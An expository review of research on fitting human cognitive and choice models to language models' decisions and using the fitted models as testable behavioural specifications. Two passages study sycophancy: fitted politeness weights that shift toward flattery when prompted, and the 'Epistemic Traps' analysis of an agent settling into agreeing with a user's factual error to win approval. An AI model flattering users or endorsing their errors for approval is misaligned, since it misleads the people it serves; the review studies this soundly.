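In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) fitted a level-k model with quantal response to the choices of people and language models in all 144 two-by-two games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. The estimated level was near 1 for people, Llama 3.1 70B and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 72B. It was 2.07 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B. Ferraz and colleagues warn that the higher estimate describes GPT-OSS's choices and doesn't show that it reasons more deeply.

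### Static players and the missing spread

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested how a model's size and settings affect its play, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the two-thirds game, larger models guessed lower numbers, but only when two of the six sizes were left out. The other four would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, so this is weak evidence that larger models reason more deeply.

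The two exceptions also show how hard it is to infer a level of reasoning from a guess. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when its weights were compressed to four bits and 44.5 at eight bits, so compression produced a guess that would otherwise look like very deep reasoning. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which is exactly level 2 if level 0 guesses 100 but fits no level if level 0 guesses 50.

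Teo also used a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Every token a player contributes gives 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Instruction-tuned models contributed more in the first round than base models, and no other setting affected first-round contributions as much. But the two Qwen2.5 versions in Ferraz and colleagues' study made the same choice in 96% of matched trials, so instruction tuning may affect cooperation more than play in general.

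Over the ten rounds, people's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model cut its contribution in an announced final round at only one temperature. Teo concludes that the models are static level-k players, which retrieve a level for a type of game and keep it. The models do look static, but we can't infer their level from this game. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token contributed, whatever the others do, so players at levels 1, 2 and 3 would all contribute nothing.

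Higher temperatures spread a model's guesses more widely around one number but didn't reproduce the separate clusters that different types of people create. In the two-thirds game, one set of model settings produced a relative spread of 0.109, compared with 0.200 for people. Pooling different settings raised it to 0.179, which is close to the human spread but doesn't show that the mixture contains the same types of reasoner as a group of people.

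### A limit on depth or a belief about others?

A player who guesses 33 may be unable to reason beyond one step. Or they may be able to reason all the way to zero but expect everyone else to guess at random. If K is the deepest level a player can reach and b is the level they expect of the others, a level-k player plays at level

min(K, b + 1)

Level-1 play could therefore mean K = 1 with any b, or b = 0 with any K of at least 1. Only K limits the player. Deeper play isn't always better: when the average guess is 36.7, the best guess is about 24, so a player who reasons further and guesses zero does worse.

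The difference between reasoning ability and beliefs about other players matters when language models play against people. Teo cites an experiment in which frontier models guessed about 18, half the human average. The models may have overestimated how rational the other players were, as some language models do when predicting people's choices in gambles. If so, their lower guesses reflect a mistaken belief and don't by themselves show greater ability.

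*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) proposes measuring a model's beliefs, its evaluation of moves and its final choice separately. One way to do this is to tell the model what its opponent will do. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), three frontier models saw the program that controlled their opponent. On an efficiency scale from 0 (the worst reply) to 1 (the best), they scored between 0.98 and 1.02, with the excess over 1 due to sampling error. Without the program, they scored between 0.71 and 0.81. The models could calculate good replies in these games, so their losses came mainly from not knowing the opponent.

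Gemma 4 31B usually reached at least level 8 in Zhang and Sarkar's recursive condition, which also fixes the belief. In Foster's game, it chose Top almost every time, as a level-1 player would. In all 16 replies that Foster read, Gemma worked out the equilibrium mix before giving reasons for a single move. In one, it wrote that it should in effect be flipping a coin, then chose Top because it had to pick something.

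That suggests a third explanation for level-1 play, which is that the model can't randomise. When Foster told models to choose a letter with a stated probability, none did so reliably without a tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. When it had a random-number tool, which adds no strategic knowledge, it drew a number in nearly every game. Its apparent level-1 behaviour then largely disappeared, as its choice of Top barely depended on the size of the prize.

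Another approach is to vary the opponent's depth and see whether the player adapts. Sohail and colleagues had people and language models play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2. They used a model that estimates a player's belief about the opponent separately from the player's maximum depth. GPT-5 mostly played one level above each opponent and scored higher against deeper ones. People adapted reliably only to level 0, and their scores fell as the opponents became deeper. The model's estimates are less certain than the scores. In 45% of trials the model found no clearly dominant belief, and a rival model described GPT-5's choices better after a penalty for complexity.

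## Does a good fit show a shared mechanism?

In Foster's game, Gemma 4 31B worked out the equilibrium mix but then chose like a level-1 player. A cognitive model that assumes shallow reasoning would have predicted its choices correctly but been wrong about how it reasoned. The same can happen with any cognitive model.

### Marr's three levels

Ku and colleagues apply Marr's three levels of analysis to language models: computational (the problem and its ideal solution), algorithmic (the procedure) and implementation (the physical parts). For example, all birds obey the same aerodynamics (computational), but some flap and others soar (algorithmic), using their muscles, bones and feathers (implementation).

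A choice model can correctly describe what a player computes but be wrong about the algorithm. Suppose a slot machine pays 6, then 0, then 9. One player remembers every payoff and averages them. Another remembers only a running estimate and the number of payoffs so far, and moves the estimate 1/n of the way towards the nth payoff. This update is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a shrinking learning rate. The second player's estimates are 6, 3 and 5, the same as the first player's averages after each payoff.

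The two players assign the machine the same value after every payoff, so we can't tell them apart by their choices. An experimenter could distinguish them by announcing that the second payoff was a mistake, without repeating its amount. The player with the full record can drop the 0 and raise the estimate to 7.5, while the other no longer knows what amount to remove.

Researchers can look inside an open-weight language model much more easily than inside a brain, but Ku and colleagues point out that a pattern of activity can represent something without causing the behaviour. The probe that predicted gpt-oss-20b's choices from its activations in the four-button task doesn't show that those activations caused the choices. Activation patching gives stronger evidence, because researchers replace the activity at one place in the network and check whether the output changes. Asking the model doesn't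 settle the question either. In Marks and Vollberg's study, ratings of feelings usually predicted choices less well than the amounts of money did.

### Four explanations of a good fit

A human choice model can fit a language model's choices for at least four reasons:

- **Copied text:** the language model has read what people choose and repeats it.
- **Shared problem structure:** it solves the same problem as people and reaches similar answers by its own route.
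- **Shared mechanism:** it goes through the steps that the theory ascribes to people.
- **Flexible equations:** the equations would have fitted almost any choices.

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler warn that a close fit alone does not support a theory with free parameters. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether other plausible results would have contradicted the theory. This is why prospect theory's near-perfect fit to GPT-5.1 was weak evidence.

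### Is jam a luxury or a staple?

Sun and colleagues tested a theory that predicts both a choice and the steps before it. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, propose that people first recognise what kind of problem they face. People read a symbol halfway between A and H as an H in "T?E" and as an A in "C?T". Similarly, jam in a supermarket aisle reminds a shopper of buying staples, while the same jam in a fancy jar on a tasting board reminds them of enjoying a treat.

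The probability of using a category depends on how often and how recently the person has used it, F, and on how similar the present problem is to it, S:

P(category c) = exp(β·F(c)·S(c)) / Σⱼ exp(β·F(j)·S(j))

This is the softmax rule applied to categories instead of options. The category then determines how much attention price and quality get:

V = w(quality)·quality − w(price)·price

A shopper who is "buying" gives price full weight and quality less. A shopper who is "consuming" does the reverse.

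Suppose a fancy jam costs £3 more than a standard one, and its extra quality is also worth £3 to the shopper. A shopper who gives both features full weight is indifferent between the jams. If the neglected feature gets half weight and β = 1, the shopper picks the fancy jam 18% of the time when buying and 82% when consuming.

A simpler account predicts the same shift. Context might push the shopper towards or away from the fancy jam by a fixed amount, here 1.5, and leave both weights at 1. The two accounts make different predictions only when the price or the quality changes.

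| Situation | Fancy jam chosen, attention account | Fancy jam chosen, fixed push |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, £3 dearer | 18% | 18% |
| Consuming, £3 dearer | 82% | 82% |
| Buying, £4 dearer | 8% | 8% |
| Consuming, £4 dearer | 73% | 62% |

Sun and colleagues built their experiment around this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury, and each question paired two neighbouring versions. Some questions had no context, and others began with one of five kinds of cue. Each kind came in two forms, one about pleasure and one about practical need. For example, the shopper might call the purchase either a treat or an ordinary one, or might pay either with a gift card or from a checking account. There were 8,800 basic questions, and varying the price and quality of the premium option brought the total to about 140,000.

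All 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the premium option more often after pleasure cues than after practical ones, on average more than twice as often. Calling the purchase a treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest. Practical cues lowered the premium rate more than pleasure cues raised it.

The weights on price and quality mostly didn't change as predicted. This test covered ten models, because the necessary token probabilities aren't available for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model was tested with five cues. In 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue, pleasure cues made the model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts. In 12%, both weights changed in the opposite direction, and in 62% only one changed as predicted. If each weight were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of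 the other, both would change as predicted in about 25% of combinations.

The models weren't choosing at random, though. Doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the decision mechanisms of language models are distinct from those of people. The 62% of combinations in which the cue raised both sensitivities or lowered both leave some room for doubt, because a change in choice consistency (β) would have the same effect. One can estimate β·w(quality) and β·w(price) from the choices, but not β itself. The theory's main prediction is about the ratio of the quality weight to the price weight, which doesn't depend on β. A cue that halved the price coefficient and cut the quality coefficient by a fifth would raise this ratio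 by 60%, as the theory predicts, but the study would count it as a mismatch. Comparing the ratios would be a fairer test. Another limitation is that the human results come from earlier studies that used different questions.

The prompts ended with "Which option should I choose?", so the models were advising a shopper and could reasonably treat the cue as information. In one practical cue, the shopper wants a replacement "without overpaying", which would lead many human advisers to recommend the cheaper option too. Part of the shift in choices may therefore be good advice rather than bias.

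### Do the models sort problems into categories?

The evidence for categorisation is better. In one test, Sun and colleagues put eight example shopping problems before a question that had no cue. As the number of examples with pleasure cues rose from zero to eight, the share of premium choices rose from 49% to 74%, as expected if recent use of a category affects choices.

Cues also had more influence for products that are neither clearly practical nor clearly pleasurable than for extremes such as dish soap and watercolour paints. Finally, cues had larger effects when the model's answer without them was uncertain.

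A model could produce the first two results without using categories. After eight shoppers who want treats, it may just expect a ninth. The pattern across products could come from a fixed shift in the log-odds, which changes few choices when the model already strongly prefers one option. For example, a shift of 1.5 raises a choice rate of 50% to 82%, but a rate of 95% only to 99%. The result for unsure choices is stronger evidence because it also holds when measured in log-odds, where a fixed shift would have the same effect on every choice. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that other theories could make similar predictions.

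Bordalo and colleagues' theory partly attributes people's sensitivity to context to limited attention. If language models had a similar limit, more computation should make them less sensitive to context, but it didn't reliably do so. Turning on thinking in four Qwen 3 models didn't reduce the effect of cues on choices, and it increased the effect for the 8B and 14B versions. Size had no consistent effect either. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B, while the two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones.

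Thinking did produce the predicted change in both weights in all four Qwen models for one cue, which is almost an instruction to focus on either enjoyment or practicalities. This result fits the idea that the models treat cues as information about the shopper, since thinking would help them use that information.

### Repeating the result of an experiment

Copied text is easiest to study when the researcher supplies it. *Mimicry without understanding* did this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two older models. The prompt described an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In the loss-averse version, half the people accepted a possible loss of $3, and most refused anything larger. In the gain-seeking version, 65% accepted a loss of $6, and 60% refused one of $7. The prompt gave the number of participants as either 10,583 or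 43. The models then chose whether to accept each of the same six tosses, in 100 separate sessions per condition.

| Model | λ, loss-averse, 10,583 people | λ, loss-averse, 43 people | λ, gain-seeking, 10,583 people | λ, gain-seeking, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The described behaviour changed both models' loss aversion (λ), but the number of participants made no reliable difference. Qwen may have just repeated the majority's answer to each toss. An agent that did this, and accepted when people were evenly split, would accept a loss of $3 and refuse one of $4 in the loss-averse version, so its estimated λ would be 1.75. In the gain-seeking version, it would accept a loss of $6 and refuse one of $7, so its λ would be 0.93. Qwen's averages are almost exactly these values.

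Testing Qwen on new amounts would show whether it had changed how it weighs losses or had only copied six answers. For example, an agent with linear value and a λ of 1.75 should also refuse a coin toss that wins $20 or loses $12, which the invented experiment didn't include.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that the models can copy people's choices without accounting for the reasons behind them. The prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, two invented currencies of equal value. Almost anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this choice isn't evidence that people liked Tenits. But the models chose guaranteed amounts more often when those amounts were in Tenits. The effect was about as strong as when the prompt said that people had accepted a smaller amount to get Tenits. It weakened when copying people would halve the expected value.

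The models also read abstracts of real research. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without any text. It rose to 1.79 after the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown, Imai and colleagues, which estimated human loss aversion at 1.96, and was 1.04 after an abstract that gave an estimate of 1.07. Qwen's λ was only 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

*Mimicry without understanding* concludes that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. However, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may have been following that instruction. How a model responds to text in a prompt is also weak evidence of how much it absorbs from similar papers during training.

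In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two older base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both models' instruction data, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same base model had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

This suggests that the biases come mainly from the base stage, but not necessarily from human choices described in the text. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, and the experiment didn't include training for long reasoning.

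### Human-like curves from arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) used no human text as training data in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*. They trained Arithmetic-GPT, a network with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 30·0.79 − 261·0.83 = −192.93. These equations use the same operations an agent needs to calculate expected value.

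In one version, the numbers had realistic frequencies. Probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, like those that English phrases express. Amounts were distributed like debits from British bank accounts, with values near 10 about nine times as common as values near 100. In another version, all numbers in the range were equally common.

Zhu and colleagues gave Arithmetic-GPT the expected-value calculations for each pair of gambles and recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input inside the network. They then fitted a regression that predicts human choice rates from the embeddings. Arithmetic-GPT doesn't choose between the gambles itself. The table shows how much of the variation in human choices each method explained in two datasets, choices13k and CPC18.

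| Method | choices13k | CPC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, equally common numbers | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers without correct answers | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, embeddings of the choice problem | 66.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choice probabilities | 14.2% | 8.3% |
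| Prospect theory | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Expected value | 31.6% | 43.9% |
| Network trained on human choices | 82.7% | 97.8% |

Arithmetic-GPT therefore carries information that predicts human choices, although its training data included none. The comparison with prospect theory is uneven, because each embedding has 320 numbers, so the regression has far more parameters to fit to human choices than prospect theory, which has only a few. But the untrained network has embeddings of the same size and does much worse, so the extra parameters can't explain the whole result.

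Realistic numbers improved the predictions only slightly, but they made a clearer difference to the shape of the embeddings. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the embeddings to one dimension, probabilities near 50% lay closer together than those near 0% or 100%, probably because the network saw mid-range probabilities less often. Prospect theory's weighting curve fitted this pattern with γ = 0.58, close to the human estimates of 0.61 and 0.69. The value curve had exponents of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses. Its loss-aversion parameter, λ, was 1.4, well below the human benchmark of 2.25 that Zhu and colleagues use, though they describe the result as a quantitative match with people.

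A λ above 1 doesn't prove that a language model has copied human choices, because human-like curves can also arise when a network learns arithmetic from data in which some numbers appear more often than others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that much of people's departure from expected value might come from errors in calculating it. Their results are compatible with this, but the network's embeddings can't show how people calculate.

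A regression on Llama 3's embeddings explained 66% of the variation in human choices in the larger dataset, but the model's own choice probabilities explained only 14%. A regression can therefore extract a human-like valuation from a network that doesn't use it to choose. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* that networks trained on large behavioural datasets often predict well but give little insight into the process. This may be true of even the best predictor in the table.

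### Telling the explanations apart

Each pair of explanations calls for a different test.

| Explanations | Test | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text or shared problem structure | Change the payoffs so that the familiar human answer becomes a bad one | A copier keeps the familiar answer, while a problem solver changes it |
| Copied text or shared mechanism | Change a condition that affects people in ways texts rarely describe | A copier misses the effect, while a shared mechanism reproduces it |
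| Copied text or flexible equations | Predict the choices with published human parameter values | Copying should give a good fit, while flexible equations may fit only after re-estimation |
| Shared problem structure or shared mechanism | Look where different procedures reach the same best answer but make different errors | Only a shared mechanism should produce the human errors |
| Shared problem structure or flexible equations | Compare the fitted model with the ideal solution | With a shared problem, the ideal solution predicts almost as well |
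| Shared mechanism or flexible equations | Name a result that the theory rules out, then run an experiment that could produce it | A shared mechanism should not produce it, while flexible equations may rule out nothing plausible |

The explanations can overlap, since a language model could learn a human procedure from text. But the tests already help explain some of the fits. For choices between stated gambles, recent models' low λ counts against simple copying. Plain expected value predicts the choices of many reasoning models well, so shared problem structure is the best explanation for those models.

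Claude Opus 5 becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. The standard power function for value can't produce this pattern if probabilities are undistorted, so Claude's choices contradict that version of the theory.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) offers preliminary evidence on whether a good fit comes from copied text or a shared mechanism. Language models prompted to act like humans reproduced human biases accurately, but in most cases they failed to match how those biases changed under mental load. A model that has learned the usual result of an experiment from its training text could show this pattern. So could a model that shares part of the human procedure but doesn't tire or get distracted, because the prompt would have to make it simulate the load as well.

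Shared problem structure and shared mechanism are the hardest explanations to separate, because systems that solve a problem well make few errors to compare. Activation patching could help if researchers state the theory's proposed steps precisely enough. In the jam experiment, they could look for activity in the network that represents "treat" or "staple", switch it from one to the other without changing the prompt, and measure how much weight the choices give to price and quality. If the choice changed but the ratio of the weights didn't, the network would be using the category differently from how the theory describes.

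## Can a fitted cognitive model serve as a behavioural specification?

A cognitive model can predict a language model's choices well enough to be useful even if it is wrong about how the language model reaches them. But its predictions may fail when conditions change, so anyone who uses a fitted cognitive model as a behavioural specification has to state the conditions in which its predictions apply and test them in those conditions.

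### What a specification needs

A specification needs a stated domain, a prediction for each case in it, a tolerated error, stability under rewording and model updates, and a test that can fail. The table gives an example for choices between gambles.

| Requirement | Too vague to check | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Financial choices | Two options with stated odds and payoffs of £1 to £20 |
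| Prediction | Fairly rational | Takes the option with the higher expected value |
| Tolerated error | Rarely goes wrong | Violations in at most 1% of cases |
| Stability | Consistent | Same limit in each of three wordings, retested after every update |
| Test | Looks right in some examples | 300 new random cases, with a pass mark fixed in advance |

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar format for companies that use AI agents. Its "behavior contract" lists the preconditions, the kinds of request, the acceptable outcomes, the checks, and the limits on time and cost. A cognitive model could supply the acceptable outcomes, even for cases nobody had written down, because its equations give a prediction for every gamble in the domain.

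*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that specifications in ordinary language are expressive but ambiguous, while formal ones are precise but hard to write for open-ended tasks. Choice equations are formal and short only because they cover a narrow class of tasks.

If the cognitive model predicts probabilities, the tester has to compare them with choice rates over many runs. The same paper recommends systematically varying the prompt and setting pass marks, such as success on at least 95% of runs. The tester should apply the pass mark to each wording separately, because a language model that always chooses correctly with nineteen wordings and never with the twentieth also averages 95%.

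### If the human values transfer too

When a cognitive model's equations and its human parameter values both predict a language model's choices, researchers can use experiments on people to predict what the language model will choose before testing it. These predictions are easy to refute if they are wrong. In the earlier coin toss that wins 10 or loses 9, an agent with β = 1 almost never accepts if it has the classic human λ, but accepts more often than not if λ = 1. A few runs would usually distinguish the two, and recent language models mostly do not show the human value of λ.

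The game in *Do Language Models Mix?* is a better candidate. The human rate of choosing Top would have been a good forecast for the language models with reasoning on, but not for Claude Haiku 5.5 with a random-number tool. So the specification still has to name the system's tools, and someone still has to test it.

### If only the equations transfer

In this case, the researcher has to re-estimate the parameters for each version of each language model. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) propose a way to measure how much skipping this step increases prediction error. They divide the error when the parameters come from other data by the error after refitting to the new data. If the old parameters give a squared error of 0.05 and new ones give 0.02, the ratio is 2.5, and refitting is probably worth the effort.

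They also tested how well methods fitted to one group of people predict the sure amount that people in another group consider as good as a gamble. They divided each method's error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to the new group. This ratio had an 81% forecast interval of 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. Such flexible methods had predicted slightly better than prospect theory within most groups.

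The difference arose when the groups had faced different gambles. When the gambles were the same, all the methods carried over from one group to the other about equally well. This is a reason to prefer a few simple equations if a system will face gambles unlike those in the test. However, the data come from people, and successive versions of a language model may differ in other ways.

After an update, the tester should compare predicted choices as well as parameters. If the chooser is near-deterministic, its choices may stay the same even when a parameter estimate changes a lot. A small change can alter many choices if many cases lie close to the switching point.

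### If expected value is enough

Many reasoning models follow expected value so closely that fitting prospect theory to their choices adds little. A better specification for these models is "take the option with the higher expected value, and the sure option in a tie". This rule has no parameters to estimate, and anyone can check choices against it by multiplying payoffs by probabilities. It predicts a definite choice in every case, so a single choice can violate it.

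The specification's domain has to exclude cases where the rule is known to fail, such as gambles with unknown odds and stories in which a low payoff has consequences beyond the money. For a language model that becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, as Claude Opus 5 does, the specification also needs a maximum stake.

### If the misfit is systematic

A cognitive model that fails in a regular way is no use as a specification, but researchers can use its residuals, the differences between observed and predicted choices, to decide what to test next. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight language models with people on 13 psychological tasks. One was the n-back task, in which the participant sees a series of items and says whether the current one matches the item n steps earlier. In this task, a lure is an item that resembles a match but isn't one.

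Like people, the language models responded to lures more often than to control items. But they gave far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items that didn't match. The models would therefore meet a specification that only required more errors on lures than on control items, but not one that required human error rates. The residuals are a reason to check whether the models report a match too readily.

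On another measure, most of the language models always chose the same wager, including some that classified items accurately. A cognitive model that assumes people bet more when they are more confident would not predict this. The obvious next test is to change the rewards for betting and see whether the language models change their wagers.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the specification is the expected-value rule, and a tester draws 300 cases at random from the stated domain and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is

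(1 − p)^300

This equals 5% when p is 0.0099. Any higher rate would produce 300 clean cases less than 5% of the time, so the tester can put the violation rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A handy approximation is the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean cases. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact number needed for a tolerance ε:

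n = log(0.05) / log(1 − ε), rounded up

A tolerance of 1% requires 299 clean cases, 0.1% requires 2,995 and 0.01% requires 29,956. No number of clean cases shows that the rate is zero. Doctors face the same problem with complications they haven't seen, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

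The bound applies only to cases drawn from the same distribution as the test. If 2% of the choices in actual use are of a kind that the test never included, and the system gets all of them wrong, its violation rate is at least 2%, even if the test found no violations. The test cases also have to be separate draws, not 300 runs of one gamble.

Scale can be a problem even if the distribution is right. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed system often answers orders of magnitude more queries than its developers tested. A 1% violation rate means 10,000 violations in a million choices, which may be acceptable for small bets but not for irreversible transfers of money.

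Requiring zero violations is also a strict test. A system with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the tolerated rate, has only a 22% chance of producing none in 300 cases. One violation in 300 raises the upper bound on that rate to about 1.6%, but it doesn't show that the true rate is above 1%.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) allows three verdicts on a promised maximum rate of violations. The promise counts as kept if the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is entirely at or below the promised rate, broken if it is entirely above, and undetermined otherwise. With a promised rate of 5% and 300 cases, up to 7 violations would mean kept, 24 or more would mean broken, and 8 to 23 would call for more tests.

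Repeated testing weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a developer keeps running new batches of 300 until one is clean. A system with a true rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing any one batch, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays valid however often the developer looks at the results.

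They bound the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure the tester hasn't seen. The bound suits developers who fix or plan for each problem as they find it. It could also help with a cognitive model whose residuals fall into recognisable types, such as always taking the first option. But it doesn't limit how often known types of failure recur.

### Following values through training

Specifications can also cover choices about what to say. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* fitted a model of human politeness to language models that chose a remark about, for example, a friend's cake. The friend's work had a private rating of one to five stars, and there were eight possible remarks, including negated ones such as "not amazing". The probability of each remark is proportional to exp(β·U), where

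U = w(inform)·I + w(kind)·K + w(image)·J

I is the log of the probability that the listener infers the true rating, and K is the average rating that the listener infers. J measures how well the remark projects a chosen balance between informing and being kind. That balance, η, runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. (The paper calls it φ.)

Suppose the cake deserves one star. After hearing "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 80% and infers an average of 1.2 stars. After "not amazing", the figures are 30% and 2.2 stars. With β = 4 and no concern for image, a speaker who puts a weight of 0.6 on informing and 0.4 on kindness chooses "terrible" over "not amazing" 68% of the time. Swapping the weights lowers that share to 30%.

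The paper tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. With a low or medium reasoning budget, η was 0.21 to 0.23 higher than without reasoning, so the models projected more concern for information. But this comparison was often between different models, such as o4-mini with reasoning and GPT-4o without. Low and medium budgets were compared on the same model, and the difference between them was not significant.

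Instructions had large effects. η was 0.49 for people asked to be informative and 0.37 for people asked to be kind. The language models moved in the same direction but much further. When the prompt told them to make someone feel good, η fell sharply and the weight on image rose, a pattern described in the paper as a signature of sycophancy. The prompt had more or less asked for flattery, so this shows that the parameters respond to instructions, but not yet that they can be used to detect flattery nobody requested.

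The paper also tracked how the fitted weights changed during training. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of feedback, using two training methods for each. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on informing than feedback that emphasised harmlessness. But the starting model seemed to matter more, and Qwen kept a higher weight on informing than Llama throughout.

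The paper attributes this partly to the data used to train the base models. The experiment can't separate the effect of those data from that of earlier post-training, because both starting models were already assistants. Whatever the cause, a developer could set a minimum for w(inform) in a specification, check the weight at every checkpoint, and stop training if it falls below that minimum.

The evidence that the fitted weights predict new remarks is modest. Their average squared error on held-out data was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters, which are a weak baseline. The held-out data also covered the same combinations of model, prompt and goal as the fitting data. The weights are therefore better suited to comparing versions on a fixed set of stories than to predicting what an assistant will write in free text about a business plan.

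### Contracts and stated confidence

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, separated a language model's preferences from its beliefs. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model first stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. It saw nine contracts in a row, with its earlier results still visible. The researchers selected the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and turned reasoning off so that it could not solve a task before stating its confidence.

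Suppose a language model has made a profit of M dollars so far and accepts only contracts with a stated probability of success above p. At exactly p, it should be indifferent:

p·u(M + 1) + (1 − p)·u(M − 1) = u(M)

Here u is the utility of total profit. The equation implies that the next dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the last one. With a threshold of 60%, it is worth two thirds as much. Barkan and colleagues estimated the threshold at each level of profit and used these estimates to build each language model's utility curve step by step.

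The thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. Every language model's utility rose with profit and every model was risk-averse, but they were all overconfident. If a model gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, and it accepts contracts at a stated 80% chance of success but succeeds half the time, its estimates imply an average profit of 60 cents per contract when the actual average is zero. Its decision rule could meet the specification for decisions while its confidence estimates fail the one for confidence, and the developer would know to work on the estimates.

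Some features of the experiment may make the decisions look more rational than they were. Barkan and colleagues fitted each threshold to the same decisions they then used to evaluate it. The language model also wrote its probability immediately before its decision, which may have made the two more likely to agree. The prompt included an instruction to decline contracts unless confident, so some of the risk aversion may come from following that instruction.

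A constant threshold of 60% fits two kinds of agent equally well: one with exponential utility for total profit, and one that treats each contract as a new gamble and has λ = 1.5. Both make the same decisions about $1 contracts, so a specification for larger contracts would need new data.

### What a misinformed agent can settle into

The contracts tested beliefs about the language model's own ability. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study an agent with mistaken beliefs about its environment and ask which actions it could keep taking in the long run. In their main example, a user makes a factual error, and the agent can either agree with the error or correct it. Each response has some probability of winning approval.

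The agent wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to one. It believes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. If it has agreed on a share z of past occasions, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = z·P(approval if it agrees) + (1 − z)·[1 − P(approval if it corrects)]

The agent agrees when θ is above 0.5. Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. A well-informed agent would always correct the user. But a misinformed agent that has always agreed learns θ = 0.6 and keeps agreeing. A misinformed agent that has always corrected learns θ = 0.2 and keeps correcting.

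| Approval if it agrees | Approval if it corrects | What the misinformed agent can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Correcting only |
| 60% | 80% | Either, depending on its history |
| 30% | 40% | Neither, so it alternates |
| 80% | 20% | Agreeing only |

Correction is the only behaviour that persists when it wins approval more than half the time and agreement wins approval less than half the time. Rewarding correction more than agreement isn't enough to ensure this. Xu and colleagues define a system as safe if no unsafe action can persist. This specification is normative, but it depends on a descriptive model of how the agent learns.

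Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, each given its ten most recent results. As predicted, the models rarely agreed with the error when correcting it was the only answer that usually won approval, and they switched answers most often when both usually failed. Xu and colleagues contrast this with the behaviour of a correctly informed agent. A harder comparison would be a rule that repeats a successful answer and otherwise switches, because it would also switch most often when both answers usually fail, yet it involves no mistaken beliefs.

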